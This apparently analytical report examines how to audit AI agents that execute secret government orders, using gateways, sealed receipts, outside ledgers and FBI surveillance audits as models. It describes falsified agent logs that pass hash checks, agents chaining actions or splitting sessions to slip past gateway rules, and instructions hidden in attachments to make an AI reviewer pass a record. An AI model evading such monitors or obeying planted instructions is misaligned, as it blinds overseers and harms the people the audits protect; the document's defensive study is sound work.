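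| Did the official seal the record first, and recently? | Sealed at 9.14; the agent acts at 9.20 | A receipt from last November |
| Is the receipt unused? | Yes | A second block, on a sister company, with the same receipt |
| Does the receipt name a reviewer and a date? | The reviewing body may open the record on 7 April | A blank date, or one in 2049 |
| Can the agent undo the action? | The operators have tested the unblocking command | An order to delete the firm's account |

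The sealing device could also confirm that none of the seven fields is empty, though stock phrases would still pass.

Ordinary software should make these checks, because a language model can misread a date or accept a false message that a valid receipt exists. Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that telling a model to ask for approval is no substitute for a gate outside the model. In the payments case, the gate would be a gateway program. Only this program would hold the agent's password to the payment system, and it would forward only the commands that pass the checks. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) requires such a gate to give the same answer to the same request every time, refuse if it can't find valid credentials or rules, let nothing run without approval, and sign a log entry for each decision.

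The gateway should log refusals too, since an official's repeated attempts to send an order without a receipt may be evidence for an investigator. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents, requires signed entries for denied and postponed actions as well as permitted ones. The official's signature could also have legal force. *Mandato* (2026) describes a system in which signing an agent's instructions is a legal act of delegation, which would make it harder for the official to blame the agent for blocking the wrong firm.

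### Muruaga's rule that evidence comes first

Muruaga built a gateway of this kind for companies whose agents use tools and pass work to other agents. It permits an action only if six conditions hold. The agent must have a verified identity. It must stay within its permissions and not combine permitted actions to produce a forbidden result. It must also act within the task and policy it was authorised for. High-impact actions need a single-use approval tied to a hash of the exact action, target and parameters. If the user declared a purpose at the start, the action must fit it. Finally, the gateway must be able to reach the evidence store.

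This last condition is the closest existing model for the receipt check. Before an action runs, the gateway stores an entry with the action, the agent, the parameters, the policy version, the decision and the hash of the previous entry. Muruaga concludes that the trail is complete, since no action can run without leaving an entry. For secret orders, requiring a signed receipt would be safer than checking whether the store is reachable, because a reachable store can still fail to save the file. The entry also has no field for an official's reasons, so those would have to come from elsewhere.

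Few of the evaluation's 3,154 cases concerned evidence. In total, 1,454 tested whether the rules blocked attack tools from two public collections, and another 1,558 came from AgentDojo, a test suite in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Muruaga designed the other 142. Some of those made the evidence store unavailable, at the start or partway through, and the gateway refused to act. It also rejected approvals that were expired, already used or attached to different parameters, tricks a dishonest official might try with a receipt. The checks took less than a quarter of a millisecond in 99% of calls on an idle laptop, not counting network delays or the time to write to the store.

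The claim of completeness assumes that every action passes through the gateway and that the adversary does not control the gateway, the store or the signing keys. These assumptions are reasonable for a company worried that a hidden instruction in an email will hijack its agent. In the payments case, however, the possible wrongdoer works for the ministry, which may run the gateway and the store and hold the keys. As with other hash chains, another party should also keep a copy of the latest hash, so that it can detect whether someone has deleted the most recent entries.

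### Why an intact log can be incomplete

A record has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were made, and it is complete if it has an entry for every order the agent carried out. A hash chain shows when an official has removed an entry, as Poindexter did with the Iran finding, but not when an official never wrote one.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turns this difference into a proof. An auditor starts with a claim, such as "every secret block that the agent carried out in March had a sealed record". Before looking at any evidence, the auditor fixes the policy, the period and actions covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. There are three possible verdicts:

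- *Contradicted*: the records establish at least one genuine violation. If the violation is a missing entry, the log that should contain the entry must be complete for that period.
- *Supported*: the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action, and each action complied.
- *Undecidable*: anything else. The auditor then names the record that would have settled the matter.

Suppose the ministry gives the auditor a signed log of 20 orders, each with a sealed record. The agent may have carried out only those 20, or it may also have carried out a 21st that the ministry never logged. The log is the same either way, so the auditor must reach the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a 21st order, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so an auditor who never wants to be wrong has to answer "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains don't help, because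 the log passes every test in both cases. A court that holds the latest hash doesn't help either, because the missing order never entered the chain.

The proof assumes that the ministry can leave out actions but doesn't invent them, and that outside record-keepers are accurate and beyond its control. On those assumptions, one unrecorded block contradicts the claim. Supporting the claim requires an outside record that would have shown any violation.

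In a hypothetical example from Zhao, a law firm's agent keeps a signed log of three emails. The log passes verification, but the mail gateway shows four emails. The method cannot determine whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the agent's account. The payments agent should therefore have credentials that no human shares. Zhao has not tested the method on real agents.

In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) tested a working system that sealed the records of agent runs with signatures, timestamps and a hash tree. Verification caught all three kinds of tampering tested, but the records scored only 0.652 out of 1 for completeness across ten scenarios. The software recorded every expected call to a model or tool but did not yet capture some other categories of event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili adds that someone who holds the signing key can sign a false record, and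 no later check will detect it.

### The experiment with 28 false records

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*. They modified aider, a coding assistant, so that its harness falsified the record. A harness is the program that passes messages between an AI model and its tools, and it usually also writes the record. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model had never written, claiming that all the tests had passed. The harness protected its record with a hash chain, which verified in all 28 runs because a hash chain shows only that nobody changed the entries later, and these entries were false from the start.

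A second program, which the harness didn't control, kept its own ledger of every message to and from the model, every process started and every file changed. The researchers compared this ledger with the record. They treated anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the record as a fabrication or an alteration, and they found all 28 this way.

That was an easy test, because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before 84 new runs, then altered copies of the records. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented or changed text in the 84 clean records. On another set it found 109 of 115 alterations, but false alarms depended heavily on the exemptions. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, 37 of 115 clean records raised an alarm. Adding exemptions after reading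 the records cut this to one. Most of the alarms came from a final tool output that the harness never sent back to the model. A ministry should expect similar false alarms in the first weeks of matching its own logs.

Reading a record closely is no substitute for having a second record. The AI reader that best told altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. Omissions were especially hard to detect. One AI reader called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. Another called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest records.

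Some gaps appeared without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its records were incomplete in 19 of 28 runs. A missing entry is therefore a reason to investigate, though the cause will often be a bug.

Dai and colleagues tested only coding tasks of up to seven minutes. They also assumed an honest operator, because someone who controls the ledger can rewrite it. As a safeguard, they compared the ledger with the model supplier's stored copies of all 708 calls in the 84 runs, and the two matched exactly. A ministry that runs a model on its own classified servers may have no such copies, but its ledger could be checked against the payment system, which must have a list of the payments to stop.

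### Matching sealed records against the payment system

An outside record is most useful when it comes from whoever receives the agent's command. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol in which each service that an agent calls signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. For secret orders, the reviewer should hold the decryption key instead, because the agent's owner is the ministry under review. The public log should again show only a daily root. Figuera admits that services have little reason to issue receipts today, but a state can require its payment system to issue them.

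Different actions need different outside records, and each has blind spots.

| Outside record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Payment system | Each block, its length and whose credentials requested it | Anything the agent does elsewhere |
| Network gateway | Which outside systems the agent contacted, and when | Work inside the ministry's own network, and usually the content of encrypted messages |
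| Compute meter | How long the AI chips ran and how heavily | What they were doing |

Suppose the payment system logged 60 blocks under the agent's credentials in March. Twelve carry a public case number that a court registry confirms, so they did not come from secret orders. That leaves 48 blocks to match against the escrow, which holds only 47 payment records that officials sealed in March.

| Result of matching | Blocks | Sealed records |
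|---|---|---|
| Number, terms and times agree | 44 | 44 |
| The block lasts 30 days, but the record allows ten | 1 | 1 |
| The block began at 11.05, but the official sealed the record at 14.20 | 1 | 1 |
| No March record for the block | 2 | 0 |
| No block for the record | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 48 | 47 |

The totals differ by one, but there are five entries to explain. One of the two blocks without a March record began at 00:10 on 1 March, and its official had sealed the record on the evening of 28 February, so nothing is wrong. The other has no record in any month. The record without a block may belong to an order that the official withdrew, or the agent may have asked a bank directly to stop the payments, so someone should ask the banks. The late record may fall under the emergency rule. If not, the gateway should have stopped both it and the 30-day block, and an engineer needs to find out how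 they got through.

Under Zhao's rules, the one block with no record contradicts the claim that every secret block had one, provided that the escrow's log is complete and nobody else could have used the agent's credentials. If the escrow lost a day's receipts, the claim becomes undecidable. Zhao advises auditors to report a lost log as a failure in its own right, because otherwise an official who can make a log disappear would gain from doing so.

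Matching needs only order numbers, hashes and times, so software can do it every night without reading the rationales. A monthly comparison would often discover that a record was missing only after a ten-day block had ended. The payment system could also release an unmatched block automatically after, say, 24 hours, which would limit the harm to the firm even if no human looked at the alert.

### When the escrow is unreachable

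Network failures will sometimes leave the agent with an order but no way to get or check a receipt. *Bounded Agents* and *Before the Tool Call* both favour refusing the order in that case. Suppose the agent needs receipts from two offices, each unreachable 1% of the time, and the ministry sends 1,000 secret orders a year. About 20 orders a year would have to wait. If one order in twenty is abusive, 19 of those 20 are legitimate, and delaying an order to block an arms payment could let the payment through.

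Letting the agent proceed during an outage is risky because officials can choose when to send an order. By the same figures, only one abusive order would go ahead without a record if officials didn't time their orders around outages. But if 10 of the year's 50 abusive orders come from officials who wait for an outage, about 30 orders fall within outages and more than a third of them are abusive. Some officials could also cause the outage themselves, by unplugging a cable or asking a technician to schedule maintenance.

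Adding a third office and accepting receipts from any two would solve most of this. If the offices fail independently, the chance that at least two of the three are unreachable is about 0.03%, which would affect about one order every three years. Their failures won't be independent if all three use the same cable, but a sealing device at the ministry that keeps working offline would help with that. The escrow would own the device, which would number its receipts in sequence, so a missing number would show up once the connection returned.

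The agent also has options between acting and refusing. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes software that returns "indeterminate" or requests fresh authorisation when information is missing or out of date. The agent still doesn't act, but the official learns what is missing and can supply it. AARM also lets a system defer a decision. For the payments order, the agent could prepare the block, keep trying to reach the escrow and alert a duty officer.

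If waiting would defeat the order's purpose, a narrow exception is probably better than none. The agent could hold the firm's payments for six hours on the word of a named official, then release them unless a receipt arrives. The escrow should keep its own log of when it was online, so that an official who claims an outage missing from the log has to explain the discrepancy. Each official should be able to use the exception only a few times, and it should never cover irreversible acts, for which the ministry needs the emergency rules approved in advance.

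### Large orders in small pieces

A receipt check covers one order at a time, so an official can divide a large order into parts that each look harmless. To block the whole shipping group, the official could block one subsidiary on Monday, another on Tuesday and the port agent on Wednesday. Each order would have a receipt, a modest rationale and a short end date.

Muruaga's gateway counters a related trick by tracking which types of action an agent has already taken. It forbids certain pairs, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an outside email. In one test, an agent avoided the forbidden pairs by reading a document, writing its contents elsewhere and then sending them internally, but a rule against that three-step sequence stopped it. These lists have to be thorough. In one collection of 544 data-stealing attacks, the full list blocked every attack, but 39.9% succeeded after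 Muruaga removed a single pair. The gateway also tracks actions only within a single session, so an attack that read the file in one session and sent it in another got through.

For secret orders, the running total has to carry over between sessions, agents and officials. The payment system is a good place to keep it because every block goes through that system. Suppose officials may block at most 2 million in payments per owner in any 30 days without prior approval. Within that period, four orders of 450,000 each against different subsidiaries of one owner total 1.8 million and go through. A fifth order of the same size would bring the total to 2.25 million, so it has to wait for a second authority's approval, even if a different official sends it.

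This works only if the payment system has accurate data on who owns each company, and ownership registers are often out of date. An official could also attack the firm through independent suppliers that aren't linked to it in any register. Stricter rules would catch more of these cases but interfere with honest work. On AgentDojo tasks, agents' completion rate for legitimate tasks was 13.9 percentage points lower with Muruaga's gateway than without it, or 8.6 points lower when the test simulated a human who approved the high-impact actions. Those figures reflect the effect of all six conditions, not just the rules on combinations.

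### Using a system without the check

An official who doesn't want a record may avoid the agent that requires one. The official could use another department's agent, if it has no gateway, or run a freely available model on a laptop and give it a colleague's password. Checking receipts inside one agent doesn't prevent this.

The payment system can close most of these routes by rejecting any secret block that lacks a receipt, whether the request comes from the official agent, a laptop or a clerk. For other actions, the ministry can confine its agents to a network with a single exit. Dai and colleagues did this in their 84 later runs, where the logging program was the only exit, and no attempt to connect another way succeeded. But a ministry's own technicians can usually open another exit, so someone outside the ministry should test the network from time to time.

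Figuera acknowledges that an action that calls no service leaves no receipt. If the ministry already holds a journalist's emails, for example, an agent can search them without contacting any outside party that would demand one. A compute meter might reveal unlogged work. If the chips ran for 9,000 hours in March and the logged tasks account for 8,200, somebody has to explain the other 800. But an email search might take only a few minutes of computing, too little to distinguish from measurement error.

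An official could also telephone a banker instead of using AI. The banker may comply, and there may be no sealed record, but the official has to persuade a person who can ask questions, refuse or testify later.

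## Who opens the records and what such reviews have found

The receipt for the payments order lets a reviewing body open the record on 7 April. Someone then has to read the rationale, look up bank file 118, question the informant's handler and act if the official was lying. Courts, inspectors general, legislative committees and independent boards already do similar work on other government secrets, and at least one proposal would create a review body inside an AI company. Nobody designed these bodies for secret orders to AI systems, but past reviews of FBI surveillance give a fair idea of what reviewers would find in sealed records.

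### What each reviewer can do

The table compares US bodies. Its last row describes a proposal, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which a former Google DeepMind researcher posted in 2026 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

| Reviewer | Access to secrets | Independence | Power to demand evidence | Power to stop an operation | Who can remove its members |
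|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal court | Judges need no clearance | High; judges serve for life | Strong, once there is a case | Yes | Congress, by impeachment |
| Inspector general | Cleared staff inside the department | Moderate; reports to the department's head and to Congress | Strong for files, weaker for testimony | No | The president |
| Intelligence committee of Congress | Members need no clearance, but their staff do | Depends on which party has the majority | Subpoenas, which are slow to enforce | Only by cutting off money | Party leaders and voters |
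| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Cleared members and staff | Both parties have seats, but the president appoints | Agency files; must ask the attorney general for a subpoena | No | The president |
| Company review body | Two or three of seven members cleared | Low; mostly employees of the seller | Contracts and usage data | No | The company's chief scientist |

Only a court could order the ministry to release the shipping firm's money. But judges normally wait for somebody to sue, and the firm does not know whom to sue. A scheme for secret orders would therefore have to require that the records go to a judge, just as the FBI must submit its surveillance applications to the FISA court.

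Judges also tend to defer to officials on secrets. FAS's *When Can a Court Reject an Agency Classification Claim?* describes a hearing in which a government lawyer argued that courts should accept any classification claim that is logical and plausible. Judge Brett Kavanaugh asked whether that would cover every case, and the lawyer replied that the executive would not submit an implausible claim. The government won the appeal in 2013. A false rationale can also be plausible, so the law should require the judge to check the facts in it.

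A court can also require detailed reasons for a secrecy order and then keep those reasons sealed. Rosen and Sujeeth (2026), in *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox*, compare two rulings by a federal appeals court in Washington. In July 2025 the court held that judges must make specific findings before they forbid a company to tell customers about a subpoena. In February 2026 it let most of the applications for such orders stay sealed in a 2017 case in which prosecutors sought the data of a Senate committee's chief investigator. The investigation was long over, but the court applied the rule that protects grand jury material.

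The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), which could read the files on that investigation, reported in December 2024 that prosecutors had mostly relied on general assertions about the need for secrecy instead of facts about the case. Inspectors general have this access because they work inside the department, but it has limits. The FBI's deputy director, Dan Bongino, declined a voluntary interview for DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). The office did not try to compel him, mainly because he had started the job near the end of the period under review. The attorney general can also forbid the office to pursue certain national security matters, though Congress must then be told.

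Congressional committees have the broadest remit, but agencies can interfere with their reviews. Starting in 2009, Senate staff read more than six million pages of CIA files on the interrogation of prisoners, using computers in a CIA-leased building. CIA employees removed documents from the system, and in 2014 the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's part of it. To reduce the risk of such interference, reviewers of sealed records should own the premises and computers they use.

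Independent boards are usually advisory, but since July 2024 the Dutch board that reviews the intelligence services has been able to order certain cyber operations stopped while they are running.

### Dismissals since January 2025

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Pentagon's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, and he gave neither. In September, federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them because he could have dismissed them again after 30 days' notice. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, was not dismissed but moved to another post that summer. DOJ OIG (2025) announced its October report on the FBI in the name of an acting inspector general, who is easier to replace.

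The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, needs three of its five members for a quorum. Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it with one member. Two of them sued, and a judge ordered their reinstatement in May, but an appeals court ruled in December that the president may dismiss members at will. The board's statute sets six-year terms but does not require the president to have a reason for ending one early. Congress could add that requirement, but courts might strike it down, since the Supreme Court took up *Trump v. Slaughter* to consider whether Congress may protect members of independent agencies from dismissal.

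For secret orders, the safest reviewers are therefore people the executive cannot appoint or dismiss on its own. Judges qualify once they are in office. The head of the GAO largely qualifies too, because only Congress can remove that person, by impeachment or a joint resolution. In the payments case, an audit office that answers to parliament could read the records and take suspicious ones to a judge, who could lift the block. Each would then do the work it does well, though the audit office would need many more staff with security clearances.

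The receipt check can give the government a reason to keep these posts filled. The gateway that controls the payments agent already confirms that a receipt names a reviewer. It could also block new secret orders while that reviewer lacks a quorum, or require a judge's prior approval until it has one. Without such a rule, a president could stop all review of sealed records by dismissing three people.

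### A review body inside an AI company

The 2026 framework for government contracts would create a seven-member body inside a company that sells AI to governments. Four members would come from AI research, two from the teams that handle government sales or deployment, and one from a field such as the law of war. The chief scientist would appoint them for staggered terms and could remove a member only with a written explanation to the others.

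The review body would judge contracts by two standards. The company's AI must not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, and it must not build profiles of people who are not already subjects of an investigation. If a contract might breach either standard, the body would have ten business days to review it before it took effect, and could extend that by ten more. If it found against the contract, the chief scientist or chief executive would have to fix the problem or explain in writing why the contract should go ahead anyway.

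The body cannot block a contract. If leadership overrides a finding and a majority of the body votes to maintain it, the override is added to a count that all employees who work on such AI see once a year. Anyone who wants to change the body's mandate or structure must give those employees 30 days' notice and disclose any outstanding adverse findings. The author, who had watched Google's 2018 AI principles lose their force, wanted to prevent executives from quietly dismantling the body.

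The count would make overrides harder to hide, but it is weak evidence. Zero overrides could mean that executives accepted every finding or that the chief scientist had appointed people who made no findings. The number may also arrive almost a year after the decision. A less prominent provision might achieve more. It lets employees ask whether leadership overrode a finding on the project they work on, requires an answer within ten business days, and allows them to then refuse to continue. That would restore a little of the friction lost when AI replaces human staff.

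The notice rule works only if the company follows it. The law on inspectors general also had a 30-day notice rule and a court to interpret it, but the dismissals went ahead anyway. A company policy has no court to enforce it, although 30 days is long enough for staff to organise and for journalists to find out.

The body would achieve very little for the payments order. Blocking a named firm's payments is neither an attack nor mass profiling, so the contract would probably go ahead at once, with a review within 15 business days. The body's members would see neither the order nor the rationale. The framework also requires the company to keep the ability to suspend service within 72 hours of a suspected violation, which would conflict with the NSPM-11 rule against vendors being able to cut off systems the forces depend on. When the proposal was posted, no major cloud provider had adopted anything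 comparable.

The body that reviews sealed records could publish each year how many records it opened, how many findings it made against officials and how many of those findings the ministry ignored, all without identifying any informants.

### What auditors found in the FBI's files

The best evidence on what sealed rationales would contain comes from the FBI. To wiretap a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States, an agent applies to the FISA court. Because the target is not present and will generally never get to contest the application, agents have had to keep a "Woods File" since 2001, with a document to support every factual claim, much like the source field in a rationale. The FBI introduced the rule after the court complained about errors in 75 applications.

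In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general published a review of four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. Investigators examined more than a million documents, interviewed over 100 people, and found 17 significant errors or omissions. They also found that an FBI lawyer had altered an email so that it said Page had not been a source for the CIA. The original email still existed, and the lawyer later pleaded guilty. But the review did not fully settle the question of motive, because investigators found no documents or testimony showing that the agents on the case had misled the court intentionally, and no satisfactory explanation for the errors.

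DOJ OIG then audited a wider selection of applications to find out whether the Page case was unusual. For its *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), auditors visited eight field offices, chose 29 of the 3,399 applications concerning Americans and US residents in fiscal years 2015 to 2019, and compared each claim in them with its file.

| What the auditors looked for | Result |
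|---|---|
| Is there a file? | The FBI could not find the original for 4 of the 29 applications |
| Does the file support the claims? | All 25 remaining applications had problems, about 20 each on average and about 65 in the worst |
| How many claims were wrong, unsupported or incomplete? | 209, in 27 applications, by the Justice Department's later count |
| How many of those were material? | 4, in 3 applications, in the department's judgement |
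| How many other claims lacked support in the file? | Another 209, though the FBI later found support elsewhere |
| Were files missing more widely? | At least 183 were missing or incomplete, out of more than 7,000 applications from 2015 to early 2020 |

Many of the errors were small, such as wrong dates. Others could easily have misled a judge. One application said the target supported an organisation but omitted evidence that the target had expressed this support to provoke the police. Another said a target had returned from a country that worried counterintelligence officers, when the file named a country on a different continent. The department classed this second error as not material.

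These results probably understate some problems. The auditors did not look for relevant facts that agents had left out, and the department itself decided which errors were material. It concluded that none had affected whether the court had sufficient grounds to approve the surveillance. The auditors also chose the 29 applications by judgement rather than at random, so the sample can't be used to estimate an error rate for all 3,399. But the way they chose the files is unlikely to explain why every file, across eight offices, had problems.

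A supervisor is supposed to sign a form stating that the file supports every claim. DOJ OIG found little evidence in the files of how thoroughly supervisors had checked, and blamed weak supervision for many of the errors. A second signature on a rationale could also reveal little about what the signer checked. Requiring the second reader to list the documents they had opened would be more useful.

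Escrow would have dealt with the missing files, because the court could have refused any application that came without a receipt for its file, but it would not have corrected the wrong dates. Reviewers should expect mistakes in most sealed rationales and need a way to tell carelessness from deceit, such as checking whether the errors mostly favour the official's case.

### Written reasons for Section 702 searches

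The FBI's searches of Section 702 data provide a larger test, with thousands of cases and short written reasons. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect foreigners' emails and calls from American companies without an individual warrant. Messages from Americans who write to those foreigners also end up in the database, and FBI staff can search for those Americans by name. Each search must aim to find foreign intelligence, be reasonably tailored to that aim, and rest on specific facts.

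From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers found a growing number of searches that broke these rules. Many came from "batch jobs", in which one mistake could produce a large number of improper searches. In 2018 the FISA court held that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated the statute and the Constitution. The FBI began to require a written justification in 2019, but staff could run the search first and write the justification before opening the results. Lawyers continued to find significant violations in 2020 and 2021.

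The rules then became stricter. Staff needed prior approval for batch jobs and for searches on politicians, journalists and religious leaders. Since September 2023 they have had to type their reasons in free text before searching for information about an American or US resident. An April 2024 law made written reasons compulsory. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each such search unless lives were at risk, and the Justice Department to audit every one within 180 days.

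Official figures show that compliance improved. HSToday reports that an FBI audit found 96% of searches compliant after the first of these reforms, up from about 82% before them. DOJ OIG put the rate at 98.6% for the year to April 2025, and *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet of March 2026, puts it at 98.9%. DOJ OIG reports that most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. Written reasons were among the reforms it examined as causes of the improvement, but the FBI introduced them alongside approvals, training and penalties, so their separate effect is unknown. The office did not examine individual searches itself and relied on Justice Department lawyers' judgements about them.

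The 98.9% figure covers only searches that the FBI identified as being about Americans. According to press accounts summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the FISA court objected on 17 March 2026 to filters that let analysts narrow a broader set of results to one American's messages without the required approval, written reason or record. The court treated this as a search for that person. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the audits and the yearly count missed such searches. The fact sheet with the 98.9% figure came out eight days after the ruling and, IBTimes UK reports, did not mention the court's findings.

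The case shows the gap between integrity and completeness. Two teams of auditors read every logged search about an American, but neither could review searches that produced no log entry. DOJ OIG had noted in October 2025 that a filtering tool in the FBI's main search system generated queries that the FBI did not track, which might have warned a careful reader. Reviewers should therefore match sealed records against the payment system before they calculate any compliance rate.

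The court's opinion is still secret because the executive decides what to declassify and missed a legal deadline of 13 September. The Justice Department has reportedly appealed.

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. That month the House voted to extend it to 2029 and to make deliberate violations of the search rules a crime, but in June the Senate declined, 47 to 52, to take up the bill, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports. The law lapsed on 12 June. Collection has continued because the FISA court's March order authorised it for a year, and as of mid-November Congress had not decided whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

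The duty to audit every search about an American had ended by 20 April 2026. FBI Director Kash Patel has told Congress that the bureau now has a "continuous double audit" of its searches, but the bureau can drop this practice. The bureau's auditing office has had more than a dozen vacancies for years, and its head resigned in April 2025 after learning that the FBI would merge the office into another division.

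### When exceptions become routine

Reviewers can read every written reason for Section 702 searches about Americans because the number of these searches has dropped sharply, from about 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 the following year. It then rose to 7,413, still only about 140 a week, in the year to November 2025, according to The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year* (2026). Some officials worry that staff now avoid searches they ought to make.

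Exceptions can remain common in hospitals that let staff "break the glass" to open restricted patient records. Staff enter a reason for each exception, and an auditor may check it later. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg examined one month of logs from a Norwegian hospital system. About 43% of some 12,000 users had used the exception, opening the files of 54% of roughly 99,000 patients. The log had almost 300,000 entries.

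Røstad and Edsberg concluded that these accesses were no longer exceptions and that nobody could realistically audit the log for misuse, because it was too long and many of the reasons were either ready-made options or uninformative. Most of the access was probably legitimate, since patients move between wards and the normal permissions were too narrow. But a nosy employee could have chosen the same reason from the menu as a nurse who needed the record. The hospitals could at least use the more informative reasons to see which permissions to widen.

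A ministry could also come to overuse secret orders if sealing a record became easier than getting a court order. In the invented figures for March, 48 of the payment system's 60 blocks were secret, which should worry a reviewer even before she opens any records. If officials keep giving the same reason, parliament should create an ordinary procedure for those cases, with a judge and notice to the firm. That would reserve the escrow for the orders that need it.

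Relying on staff to report their own mistakes is inadequate. GAO (2026) looked at FBI "assessments", preliminary inquiries that agents can open without evidence of a crime. The FBI relies on staff to report their own breaches of the rules and acknowledges that this probably undercounts them. Justice Department auditors check a sample of each field office's national security assessments, but they visit only about every four years, and an agent may well have left the office by then.

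### How many records to read

If reviewers can't read everything, they can draw a random sample. Let *f* be the share of records they check and *k* the number of abusive orders. The record of each abusive order has a 1 − *f* chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all of them are left out is about (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance that the sample contains at least one is therefore about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

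| Share of records checked | One abusive order | Ten abusive orders | Fifty abusive orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

If reviewers check 5% of records, an official who blocks one political donor's payments has a 95% chance of escaping review. An official who does it ten times has a 60% chance of escaping it every time. The sample is therefore much better at revealing a ministry's pattern of abuse than at catching any particular case.

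The formula also assumes that a reviewer recognises every abusive order she reads about. If she recognises only half of them, a 5% sample works like a 2.5% sample, and the chance of catching at least one of ten abusive orders falls from 40% to 22%.

The FBI audit covered under 1% of the 3,399 applications, but it found many problems because the fault it looked for was in nearly every file. A small sample is much less likely to catch rare abuse, so a clean result is weak evidence that there was none. If ten of the applications had been fraudulent, a random sample of the same size would have had about an 8% chance of including even one.

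Reviewers can find more abusive orders by reading all of the riskiest records and a sample of the rest. The Section 702 rules already single out searches about politicians, candidates, the media and religious groups. Suppose a ministry issues 1,000 secret orders a year, 100 of them against people or firms with political links. If 50 of the 1,000 are abusive and 30 of those are in the political group, a reviewer who reads that whole group and a random 5% of the other 900 reads 145 records and can expect to find 31 abusive orders. Reading 145 records chosen at random from all 1,000 would turn up about seven.

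Officials will learn which categories receive full attention and may describe a target differently to avoid them. Software should therefore sort the orders using outside data, such as the public register of political donations. Part of the sample should always be random, and the reviewers should draw that part after the records are sealed, so that no official knows in advance which records will be read.

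How much a ministry can review depends partly on its budget. If checking one rationale against its sources takes two days, 1,000 records a year would occupy about nine people full-time, which is a small expense for a security ministry. Checking the records of a payments agent that carries out 100,000 minor orders a year would take around 900 people, so reading everything would be practical only with software.

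### AI reviewers in a secure facility

An AI reviewer could read every record on the reviewing body's own computers, with no outside connection. It could check that each cited file exists and predates the order, compare amounts and names, find the same phrase in forty rationales, and notice that one official's blocks mostly affected donors to one party. Much of this is hard for people because it requires remembering thousands of documents. The AI reviewer would pass suspicious records to human colleagues with a list of questions, since it cannot judge a nervous informant's handler in person.

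In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the best AI reader flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones. If an AI reviewer did as well on 1,000 rationales, 50 of them abusive, it would flag about 24 abusive rationales and 48 honest ones. People who instead read 72 rationales at random would find only three or four abusive ones. Even a mediocre AI reader would therefore help reviewers a great deal, as long as nobody treats a flag as proof.

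The comparison may be too favorable, because the experiment used tampered logs of coding work, not rationales written to look honest. The AI reviewer's advantage would come mostly from outside files and patterns across records, so it needs access to both.

An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the system it reviews. If the official used a language model to draft the rationale, a reviewer built on the same model may find the draft convincing for the same reasons. If somebody has secretly trained that model to favour certain officials, the fault would affect both the agent and its reviewer. Buying the reviewer from another company helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer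 60% of the time. Larger, more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Shared mistakes reduce the value of a second AI reviewer. If each reviewer misses half of the abusive orders and their mistakes are independent, 25% of abusive orders get past both. If the second reviewer instead misses four-fifths of the orders the first misses, that figure rises to 40%.

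Officials could also write records to get past an AI reviewer. An official with a copy of the same model could rewrite a rationale until the model no longer flagged it. Officials could also hide an instruction in an attachment telling the reviewer to pass the record. The reviewing body should keep its model and instructions secret, change them periodically, and have separate software strip hidden text from attachments. It should also record every version of the model it uses so that another body can repeat the review.

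Reading every record also creates a security risk, because every record must be decrypted. A machine that holds thousands of readable rationales at once would undo much of the protection that separate keys provide. It could instead open them one at a time, keep only the structured details it needs for comparisons, such as dates, targets and file numbers, and erase the rest, although the details it kept would still be valuable to a thief.

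People should also keep checking a random sample of the records that the AI reviewer passes. In the example, it would pass about 928 records, including some 26 abusive ones. Checking 5% of them would mean reading 46 more records, with about a 74% chance of including at least one abusive one. If the human reviewers recognise it as abusive, they can search earlier records for others like it.

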